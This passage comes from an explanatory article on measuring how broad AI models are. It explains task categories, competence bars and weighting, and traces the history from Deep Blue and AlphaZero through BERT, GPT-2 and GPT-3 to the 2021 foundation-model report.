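# How broad are frontier language models? Measuring capability across task categories, from Deep Blue to foundation models

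## What it means to call a model broad

The breadth of an AI model is the range of different kinds of task that it can do to a given standard. Engineers have often built systems with a breadth of one, such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could only play chess. A large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text, can translate a letter, add up an invoice and write a short program without anyone rebuilding it for each job. Many such models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others can then adapt to many uses. People commonly say that these models can do hundreds of kinds of task, but it is hard to put a number on their breadth because tasks do not divide naturally into separate kinds.

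Standard definitions of general-purpose AI don't specify how to count tasks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks, and narrow AI as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones. These definitions don't settle when two tasks are "very similar" or how many make a variety, and the report notes that the field has no widely accepted classification of what AI systems can do. It uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, so a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and which models qualify changes as new ones come out.

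### Tasks, benchmarks and capabilities

A task consists of instructions, a range of inputs and a rule for scoring the output. In *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), David Schlangen treats a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and distinguishes two ways of specifying it. The first is a description in words, for example that the output must be a French translation of the English input, and the second is a set of examples that pair inputs with correct outputs. The examples can cover less than the description. A thousand sentence pairs from parliamentary debates fit the description "English–French translation", but a model that does well on them may still translate slang or verse badly. Claims about what a model can do often name a broader task than the one tested.

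A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a research community adopts them as its shared standard. The paper also raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark can give the same score every time without measuring that ability well.

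A capability is an underlying ability that an evaluator infers from performance on several tasks, though Bengio and colleagues use the word for the tasks themselves. A model that gets a reasoning problem wrong may be weak at reasoning, but Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, point out that the fault may equally lie in memory or attention, or in coordinating them. Successes are just as hard to interpret. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, follows Schlangen in holding that a task is good evidence of a capability only if success depends on something that one can define apart from the task and that carries over to other tasks. A model that passes six tests may therefore be using six capabilities or only two.

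Most counts of breadth use task categories, which are groups of tasks that the evaluator treats as one kind. The granularity of a list of categories is how finely it divides tasks. For example, "translation" is a coarser category than "translating English contracts into Swahili."

### Breadth and depth

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems separately on breadth and on depth, which is how well a system does a given task. They classify AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, as superhuman and narrow because it does one task better than the world's top scientists. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging", meaning roughly level with or somewhat better than an unskilled person on most tasks.

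Breadth and depth are separate, but a claim about breadth has to specify some level of depth. Otherwise, a program that gave plausible but nonsensical answers on every subject would count as perfectly broad. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics, perform many tasks and work in several languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct has not yet earned credit for those tasks.

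Their own scheme has drawn the opposite complaint, that it measures breadth less finely than depth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that it allows only two values for breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade breadth in levels instead. The upper levels run from success in several task domains, through success in most human cognitive domains, to success across the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

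The breadth of a model is hard to estimate because models tend to have a jagged profile, with great strength in some areas and weakness in others that people usually find no harder. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea of a "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Access to AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Evaluators have to test easy tasks as well as hard ones, because they can't assume that a jagged model that solves a hard algebra problem can also count, as they safely could with a person.

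Put as a formula, breadth is the share of categories whose score reaches the competence bar, the score a model must reach for a task to count as one it can do:

breadth = (number of categories with a score at or above the bar) ÷ (number of categories)

If some categories matter more than others, each gets a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and breadth is the total weight of the categories the model passes. Anyone using this formula has to choose which tasks to include, how to divide them into categories, what counts as passing, and how much weight each category gets.

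### One set of scores, counted four ways

Suppose that a model takes six tests, each marked out of 100.

| Test | Score | Bar of 70 | Bar of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | 90 | pass | pass |
| English–German translation | 88 | pass | pass |
| English–Swahili translation | 55 | fail | fail |
| Sums | 80 | pass | fail |
| Sorting | 95 | pass | pass |
| Contract review | 60 | fail | fail |
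| *Three translation tests merged (mean)* | *77.7* | *pass* | *fail* |

With a bar of 70, the model passes four of the six tasks, a breadth of 67%. Another evaluator might treat translation as a single category and average the three language pairs. Translation then scores 77.7 and passes, so the model passes three of four categories, a breadth of 75%. With a bar of 85, the model passes three of the six tasks, or 50%, but only sorting passes on the merged list, which gives a breadth of 25%.

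The model's answers are the same in all four cases. Merging the translation tests raises the percentage when the passing score is 70 and halves it when the passing score is 85. A coarser list of categories therefore does not consistently raise or lower the percentage, and no fixed correction would convert one evaluator's percentage into another's.

The plain average does not measure breadth, although it is nearly the same over the six tasks (78.0) as over the four categories (78.2). A model that scored 78 on every test would have the same average, but its breadth would be 100% at the lower bar and zero at the higher one. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems with equal averages may fail in different places, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

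### How evaluators make the choices

Of the four, the task list is the easiest to manipulate. Dropping contract review from the example raises the breadth at a bar of 70 from 67% to 80%. Adding ten more languages in which the model does as badly as in Swahili instead lowers it to 25%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, objects to performance-based definitions because the party making the claim picks the tasks. The paper also gives the best defence of such definitions, which is practical. If a system does expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding further proof of generality can look like metaphysics. That is a fair answer for an employer whose jobs are on the list, but it doesn't help with jobs that nobody tested.

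A list of tasks can give a misleading picture of breadth even when nobody intends it to. Raji and colleagues argue that the builders of supposedly general benchmarks mostly gathered whatever tasks were easily available. They compare the result to a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the world and finally opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. In their view, no finite dataset can stand for general ability. The argument is strong against claims to have measured everything, but weaker against a benchmark that samples fairly from a defined population of tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list every task a general system could do, and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

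The boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of bookkeeping. *Benchy* (2026), which describes a software system for running benchmarks, records the operation, subject domain and language of each test separately, so "translate" is a single task with an ordered pair of languages attached. Under that scheme, the example contains one translation task in three language settings, and an evaluator can use the same records to report three tasks or one. How the evaluator combines the scores after merging matters more. With a mean, high scores in French and German offset the low score in Swahili. If a category scored only as high as its weakest member, translation would get 55 and fail, and the breadth at a bar of 70 would be 50% instead of 75%. Real models have shown much wider gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in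 the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Weighting the two equally gives an average of about 46%, more than 30 points away from either score.

A score of 70 per cent means little by itself. It is poor for sorting short lists, but for reviewing difficult contracts it may be better than most lawyers manage. Many researchers therefore compare models with people. Morris and colleagues call a system "competent" if it performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want every test to have a human baseline, meaning the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Their group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare a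 system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against fluent, literate adults. The median is therefore a very different bar in the two schemes. Most adults with a school-leaving certificate have never reviewed a contract, so a model could beat the median adult and still do worse than nearly every contract lawyer.

Any sharp bar can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in breadth. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can give widely different results when it repeats the same task. If a second run lowered the example model's German score from 88 to 84, its breadth on the six-task list at a bar of 85 would drop from 50% to 33%.

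An evaluator who never mentions weights has still set them, usually by counting every item on the list equally. On the six-task list, translation carries half the total weight. After the merger it carries a quarter, which is part of the reason the percentages changed. A law firm might reasonably give contract review half the weight and divide the rest equally among the other five tasks. At a bar of 70, the model's breadth for that firm is 40%. Dhar and colleagues define breadth as a model's expected performance over a probability distribution of tasks, so tasks that are more likely to come up count for more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level for the majority of domains in effect counts each domain equally. The first approach suits a buyer who knows what work is coming. The second gives rare kinds of work the same weight as common ones, which makes sense if the question is about range and not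 usefulness.

Morris and colleagues decline to name the percentage at which a model would count as "general". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. Researchers and lawmakers have tried to measure or define breadth with collections of benchmarks, tests of human mental abilities, lists of occupations and statutes, making the four choices differently each time.

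## Deep Blue: a machine built for one task

In May 1997 Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Garry Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in Philadelphia the year before. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, Kasparov won the first game of the rematch in New York and Deep Blue won the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth, making the final score 3.5–2.5.

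### How Deep Blue chose a move

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, explained how they worked in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). The basic method comes from a design the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The computer lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own replies to those, which produces a branching tree of positions. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. This is a formula based on features such as which pieces each side has left, and its scores are usually in units of pawns. The program then works back up the tree using a rule called minimax, which gives each position the score of the best position it can lead to if it is the computer's turn, and of the worst if it is the opponent's.

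Suppose the computer can move a knight or a bishop. After the knight move, the opponent can choose between positions worth +3 and −1 pawns to the computer, and after the bishop move, between +0.5 and +1. A good opponent will pick the lower number each time, so the knight move is worth −1 and the bishop move +0.5, and the computer moves the bishop. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip much of the tree. If it has already scored the bishop move at +0.5 and then finds the −1 reply to the knight move, it can reject the knight move without looking at any other replies. With pruning, a program that usually tries the best moves first can look about twice as far ahead.

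Deep Blue ran this search on 30 processors of an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial supercomputer, and on 480 custom chess chips that those processors controlled. In a search 12 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, ordinary software handled the first eight moves and the chips handled the last four. Because the tree branches quickly, those last four moves contained more than 99% of the positions. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole machine sustained about 200 million. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position.

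The evaluation function added up the values of the patterns it found in a position. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu describe roughly 8,000 patterns in their 2002 account, and the team set most of the values by hand. The 1996 defeat had convinced the team that speed was not enough. The match was tied after four games, but Kasparov won the last two by exploiting gaps in the machine's chess knowledge. For the rematch, Hsu put as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip and made the values adjustable so the team could change them between games.

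Almost all of this knowledge came from people. Campbell, the team's AI specialist, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that machine-learning methods for games were then too primitive to help much. Joel Benjamin and other grandmasters chose opening moves for the machine and played practice games against it to find its weaknesses. Deep Blue also had databases that gave the correct result for positions with only a few pieces left.

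### What else the parts could have done

The host computer was the most general part of Deep Blue. Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues reported within a year of the match that similar machines were doing hundreds of scientific and commercial jobs at more than 2,800 sites. The search method could also be used for other games, since minimax needs only two players who take turns, a list of legal moves and some way of scoring positions. The strongest programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, used much the same search.

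The rest was useful only for chess. The circuits that generated moves could generate only chess moves, and the 8,000 patterns, the opening moves and the endgame databases didn't apply to any other game. IBM says Deep Blue's architecture was later used in financial modelling, data mining and drug research. That is plausible for the way it spread a large calculation over many processors, but not for its chess-specific circuits, such as those that checked whether a king was safe.

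In engineering terms, a system is narrow if people would have to rebuild most of it before it could do a second task. The chip that Deep Blue used for chess had taken three years to design, and to make the machine play shogi, IBM would have had to design new chips for a larger board on which captured pieces change sides and return to play. IBM would also have needed new patterns, new values for them and advice from shogi masters.

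### McCarthy on generality

The computer scientist John McCarthy had complained about this kind of rebuilding long before Deep Blue. He chose generality as the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, but didn't have a version he was willing to publish until 1986. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the lack of generality in AI programs had been obvious "even in 1958". A small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with how it stored its data.

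McCarthy also complained that nobody knew how to build a database of common-sense knowledge that any program could consult. For example, the medical program MYCIN had many rules for working out which bacterium was making a patient ill, but it could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Its knowledge was useful only for diagnosis. McCarthy wanted programs to store facts in a form that did not depend on how they would be used. A program could then use the fact that collisions are noisy to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to conclude from silence that two cars did not collide.

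Researchers had already tried to write general programs. In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed the General Problem Solver, which treated every problem as one of turning one expression into another by permitted rules. McCarthy credited it as the first system to separate problem-solving from the subject of the problem. He thought it failed because most problems don't take that form and most of the knowledge needed to solve them doesn't fit into such rules. An even more general scheme, by R. M. Friedberg, represented behaviour as a computer program and learned by changing the program at random, but it only learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

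McCarthy's own solution, writing common-sense facts in formal logic, also had problems. A rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and critics can always think of more. By 1986 he had logical tools for handling exceptions, but he admitted that the general database "still seems elusive" and said he might be discouraged from the logical approach if other approaches were having significant success at generality.

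### AlphaZero: one method, three networks

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, took one of those other approaches. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games to study. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe the procedure. A neural network with adjustable numbers θ takes in a position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. These guide a search that tries out many continuations, favouring moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried. The search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

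l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The term −πᵀ log p is large when the network gave low probabilities to moves that the search rated highly. The final term penalizes large values of θ. Nothing in the formula refers to chess, so the same procedure can train a network for any game with the right structure.

Programmers still had to supply the rules of each game and a way to encode its board and moves. The encodings differ a good deal, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set out in an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The chess network chooses among 4,672 conceivable moves, the shogi network among 11,259 and the Go network among 362. This is far less work than designing a chip:

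| Part | Deep Blue | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Wired into the chips | Supplied by programmers for each game |
| Scoring of positions | About 8,000 patterns, mostly tuned by hand | Learned from self-play |
| Opening moves | Chosen with grandmasters | Learned from self-play |
| Endgames | Databases | Learned from self-play |
| Change needed for shogi | New chips, patterns and data | New rules and encoding, then 12 hours of training |

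AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against DeepMind's own AlphaGo Zero. Older programs that could play many games had played them poorly. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

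But no single network played all three games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights each time. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess network can't play Go because it has no input for a 19×19 board and no output for placing a stone. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a post for a wider audience, calls the program "a single system", which is true of the learning procedure but not of the networks it produced.

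A general method can be used for many tasks by training a new system for each one, while a general system can do many tasks once trained. On a list of three games (chess, shogi and Go), the AlphaZero method has a breadth of 100%, but each of its trained networks has a breadth of 33%.

A single program could blur this distinction by identifying the game on the board and running the matching one of the three networks. It would play all three games, and a user might not care how. But a fourth game would need its own training run, which would gain nothing from the other three. Gato, a later DeepMind model, instead did hundreds of tasks with a single network, and today's language models rely on pretraining, in which one long training run on broad data serves many later tasks.

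### Three tasks or one category?

Chess, shogi and Go are three tasks under the definition of a task as instructions, inputs and a scoring rule, but they may belong to one category. In all three, two players take turns, both can see the whole board, and the rules settle who has won. A computer can also simulate the rules perfectly, which let AlphaZero play millions of practice games. In Quanta Magazine (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would carry over easily to other problems, because games are "a very, very unusual thing". Similarly, Scientific American reported a commentary on AlphaZero in which Campbell noted that board games are easier to analyse than poker, because poker players can't see all of each other's cards.

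There is also a case for separating Go from chess and shogi. In Go, a pattern of stones works the same way anywhere on the board, and the only moves are to place a stone or pass. In chess and shogi, a move can depend on where a piece stands, and some pieces can cross the whole board in one move. These differences mattered a great deal to earlier programmers. *Learning to Play* notes that hand-written scoring rules worked well for chess and shogi, but that nobody found ones that worked for Go. An engineer in 2010 could reasonably have put chess and shogi in one category and Go in another. AlphaZero gave the same engineer a reason to merge the categories, although the games themselves had not changed.

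Merging categories changes the count here, as it did with the translation tests. On a list of these three games and seven unrelated kinds of task, a system that can only play the games has a breadth of 30% if each game counts separately, and 12.5% if the games count as one category out of eight. The lower figure seems fairer for a claim about AI in general, because the three games share the features that made AlphaZero's training possible. But a tournament organiser who needs an opponent for each game has good reason to count them separately.

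### The case for narrow systems

Narrowness was a sensible choice for IBM, which wanted only to beat the world chess champion. A buyer who gives chess all the weight would score Deep Blue's breadth at 100%. Specialising also made the machine faster. Circuits can do many small checks at once, so Hsu could use methods that would have been too slow in software. He estimated that a single chip did the work of about 100 billion ordinary instructions a second.

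AlphaZero's victories do not show that general methods always beat specialised ones. DeepMind used 5,000 processors designed by its parent company to generate AlphaZero's practice games, whereas Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. At Go, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero, but DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million. Silver and colleagues also thought it likely that some of the specialised techniques in conventional chess programs would have made AlphaZero stronger. They left those techniques out to test learning from self-play alone.

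Specialised systems also remain in wide use. Chess programs that run on a phone can now beat the strongest human players, and AlphaFold is useful to biologists even though it does little besides predict protein shapes. A narrow system is less useful when its owner wants to do something different. Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM declined, and Deep Blue went to the Smithsonian. Campbell told Scientific American that the team had achieved its goal and wanted to move on to other research.

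## The foundation-model idea: one pretrained model for many tasks

DeepMind followed normal practice in training AlphaZero's chess and shogi networks separately, so neither network benefited from the other's training. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), the computer scientist Rich Caruana called learning one task at a time the standard method in machine learning and argued that it often wasted useful information. Over the next twenty-odd years, researchers went from training one network on a few related tasks to training one on a large sample of the web and describing each new task to it in words.

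### Learning related tasks together

Caruana gave a single network one output for each of several tasks and a hidden layer that all the outputs shared. A hidden layer is an intermediate stage where the network builds its own features of the input, such as the position of an edge. A feature that develops because it helps with one task is also available for the others. This is a form of transfer learning, which uses what a system learned on one task to improve it at another.

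In one experiment, Caruana trained networks to choose a steering direction from a single line of 32 pixels in a simulated road image. Some networks learned only to steer, while another also learned eight other tasks, such as finding the road's edges and centre. The nine-task network had a steering error of 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the best steering-only network trained on the same images. Learning the tasks together made almost no difference on three of the nine.

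Caruana mostly used extra tasks to get a better result on one main task. To estimate a pneumonia patient's risk, he trained a network to predict the results of 35 laboratory tests as well, because they were in the historical records but doctors wouldn't have them when deciding whether to admit someone. Nobody needed these predictions for their own sake, so it is unclear whether they should count as separate tasks. The count is also unclear for the road network. Most of its extra tasks concerned things a driver looks at in order to steer, so an evaluator could reasonably count nine tasks or one.

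### Ten language tasks in one format

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) set out to build one model for a broad range of tasks. They turned ten language tasks that researchers usually handled separately, including translation, summarization and judging whether a film review was positive, into question answering. Each example had a context, a question and an answer. For translation, the context was an English sentence and the question was a request for its German translation. Because the question identified the task, one network could do all ten without task-specific components.

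The benchmark, known as decaNLP, scores each task from 0 to 100 and adds the results, for a maximum of 1,000. The best joint network scored 571.7. McCann and colleagues gave no total for ten separately trained networks, since these don't form one system without some way of choosing among them, but their scores add up to 586.1. The two totals are close even though some of the individual scores are far apart:

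| Task | Separate networks | Joint network |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| Film reviews | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| English–German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Writing database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Finding kinds of fact not seen in training | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| *All ten tasks, added* | *586.1* | *571.7* |

Joint training roughly halved the translation score and more than doubled the score for finding new kinds of fact. These scores are also hard to turn into a measure of breadth, because no single threshold suits all ten. A score of 50 would be excellent for translation, where it measures overlap with a human translation, but random guessing would score 50 on film reviews.

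The shared format also helped with tasks outside the ten. The joint network classified Amazon and Yelp reviews with 82.1% and 80.8% accuracy without training on either. It lost little accuracy when the researchers replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry". McCann and colleagues wrote that the ten tasks "appear disparate until unified as question answering". One interface can serve many tasks, but the tasks still differ in what a correct answer requires, as the translation score shows. If a shared format were enough to merge tasks, almost anything people can phrase as a question would belong to a single task, and the Decathlon would count as one task instead of ten.

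### BERT: pretrain once, fine-tune for each task

The joint network still needed a labelled dataset for each of its ten tasks. Later in 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a two-stage method that needed far less labelled data. The first stage, pretraining, is a long training run on broad data before anyone has picked a task. The second stage, fine-tuning, is a shorter run on labelled examples of one task. It adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

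Devlin and colleagues at Google pretrained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word fragments at random, hid most of them and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The text itself provides the right answers for both tasks, so nobody has to label it. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it let them train on far more text than people could have labelled.

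BERT set records on eleven tasks, and fine-tuning it took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model. One of these tests, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had only 2,500 labelled examples. The larger version of BERT scored 70.1% on that test, compared with 56.0% for GPT.

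Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each of the eleven tasks, so no single finished copy did all of them. AlphaZero likewise used a separate network for each of its three games, but every copy of BERT started from the same pretrained parameters and kept much of what it had learned in pretraining. BERT's breadth is eleven tasks if an evaluator counts what people can make from the pretrained model, but one if the evaluator counts what a single finished copy does.

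### GPT-2: learning tasks by predicting text

OpenAI wanted to do without the labelled examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described existing systems as "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists". They doubted that adding labelled tasks one at a time would produce them. A network usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples to learn a general pattern, so learning to generalize across tasks might take hundreds or thousands of tasks. The two most ambitious attempts at that point had used 10 and 17 tasks.

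Their model, GPT-2, learned only to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the pieces in order, the probability of the whole text is

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training raises the probabilities the model assigns to the words that actually come next. A varied body of text contains many examples of translation and summarization, although the formula has no term for either. If a web page quotes a French sentence and continues "which translates as", a model that understands French will predict the next words better than one that doesn't. A model also needs facts to complete an encyclopedia entry, and it needs to identify the main point of a long post to predict the summary at the end.

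Radford and colleagues put the argument more formally. A system that does one task estimates p(output | input), while a general one has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same sentence could need translating or summarizing. Language can express the task, input and output as a single string, such as "translate to French", an English sentence and then its French translation. To predict the last part of that string, a model has to translate the sentence. A model that predicted all such strings perfectly would therefore translate perfectly. Real models are far from perfect prediction, and in early experiments Radford and colleagues found that tasks took much longer to learn this way than from labelled examples. The argument also applies only to tasks that appear in text.

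The researchers collected the text by following links that Reddit users had shared and at least a few others had upvoted. This gave them 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. They removed non-English pages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, much of it quoted on English pages.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and set records on seven of eight datasets that measure text prediction. It worked out what ambiguous pronouns referred to with 70.7% accuracy, up from a previous best of 63.7%. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) puts human accuracy on that test above 92%. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55, compared with about 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.

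GPT-2 did poorly on some other tasks. Radford and colleagues got it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after the text. The summaries scored 21.4 for overlap with human ones, barely more than the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random. Without the cue, the score fell to 15.0, so the cue did prompt the model to summarize. GPT-2 scored 11.5 for translation from French into English, while the best system that had also learned without paired translations scored 33.5. On a set of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. An evaluator who required only some sign of the right behaviour could have credited it with all of these tasks. Radford and colleagues thought its performance without task-specific training was "far from use-able" in practice.

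### GPT-3: examples in the prompt

The next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave several reasons for avoiding fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task, often with thousands of labelled examples, whereas people can usually pick up a language task from an instruction or a few examples. A large model can also learn accidental patterns in a narrow dataset, so that its test score overstates how well it does the task in general.

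Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. A one-shot test adds one example, and a few-shot test adds as many as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The model's parameters don't change in any of these tests. The examples are part of the text the model continues, so they have no effect on a later prompt that leaves them out. Radford and colleagues had used "zero-shot" more loosely, for any test without further training, including GPT-2 translation tests with example pairs in the prompt.

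The same model got very different scores depending on the number of examples:

| Test (% correct) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
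| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At a bar of 60%, GPT-3 passes two of these six tests with no examples and four with many, so its breadth on this list rises from 33% to 67%. Its score on the analogies rises from below the average college applicant's 57% to above it. Evaluators therefore have to choose how much help to give, as well as the task list, categories, bar and weights. Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot or zero-shot tests were the fairest comparison with people, who rarely get dozens of examples. Someone who wants to know what a model can be made to do would choose the few-shot scores.

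The symbol-removal result suggests that GPT-3 was learning from the prompt, since it almost never succeeded without examples and the task is too odd to be common on the web. But Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks from a prompt or recognizes tasks from its pretraining. On some tasks, examples didn't help. When GPT-3 had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% with 32 examples, which is no better than guessing. That test is part of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, above a fine-tuned BERT's 69.0 but well below the record of 89.0.

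With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80.2%. Accuracy fell to about 25% for four digits and below 10% for five. A tester who stopped at three digits would have concluded that the model could add. To check whether it had memorized the sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

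Memorization was a larger concern for the other tests, because a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the answers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged any test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. In a quarter of the benchmarks, they flagged more than half the items. Scores on the remaining items were mostly about the same as scores on the full benchmarks, which suggests that leaked answers did not produce the main results.

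GPT-3 could also write short news articles that readers could barely tell from real ones. About 80 people in the United States tried to tell them apart and were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The articles read like real news, but they would fail a fact-check because GPT-3 had no access to the events it described and made up details.

### The 2021 Stanford report

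*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data, usually by self-supervised learning, and can be adapted, for instance by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks", meaning the tasks people use the model for after pretraining. The 200-page report, by more than 100 people, was the first publication of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Stanford announced the centre on 18 August 2021, with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments (Stanford HAI, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)*, 2021).

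The definition doesn't specify how many tasks a model must do, how to tell two tasks apart or how well the model must do each one. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 could do "a passable job" on a wide range of tasks, without defining passable. They named BERT and GPT-3 as clear cases, so a model could qualify whether it needed a separate copy for each task, like BERT, or did many tasks from prompts, like GPT-3. The decaNLP network is harder to classify. McCann and colleagues trained it on ten labelled datasets and then adapted it to two new tasks, translating into Czech and picking out names in text. The definition doesn't settle whether ten datasets are broad data or whether twelve tasks are a wide range.

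This vagueness did little harm to the report's main purpose, which was to describe a change in how people build AI. Bommasani and colleagues organized that history around two themes, emergence and homogenization. By emergence they meant that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone designing it. By homogenization they meant that more and more applications rely on the same methods or models. Both had increased in three steps:

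| Period | What emerged from training | What became shared |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to do a task | Learning algorithms |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | Features of the input | Network designs |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Functions such as learning from a prompt | The model itself |

The two themes explain why the breadth of a single model matters to people who never use it directly. By 2021, nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT, which Google's search engine also used. An improvement to a shared model could help every system built on it, but each of those systems could also inherit its flaws. Since the model's abilities had emerged from training, its developers had no list of what it could do or where it would fail.

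Bommasani and colleagues also saw that this made evaluation harder. Because a foundation model is "one step removed from specific tasks", a test score reflects both the model and how it was adapted. They proposed measuring a model's abilities directly. Separately, they proposed comparing adapted models while controlling the data and computing power used to adapt them, and GPT-3's six scores show why those controls matter.

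### Why "foundation"?

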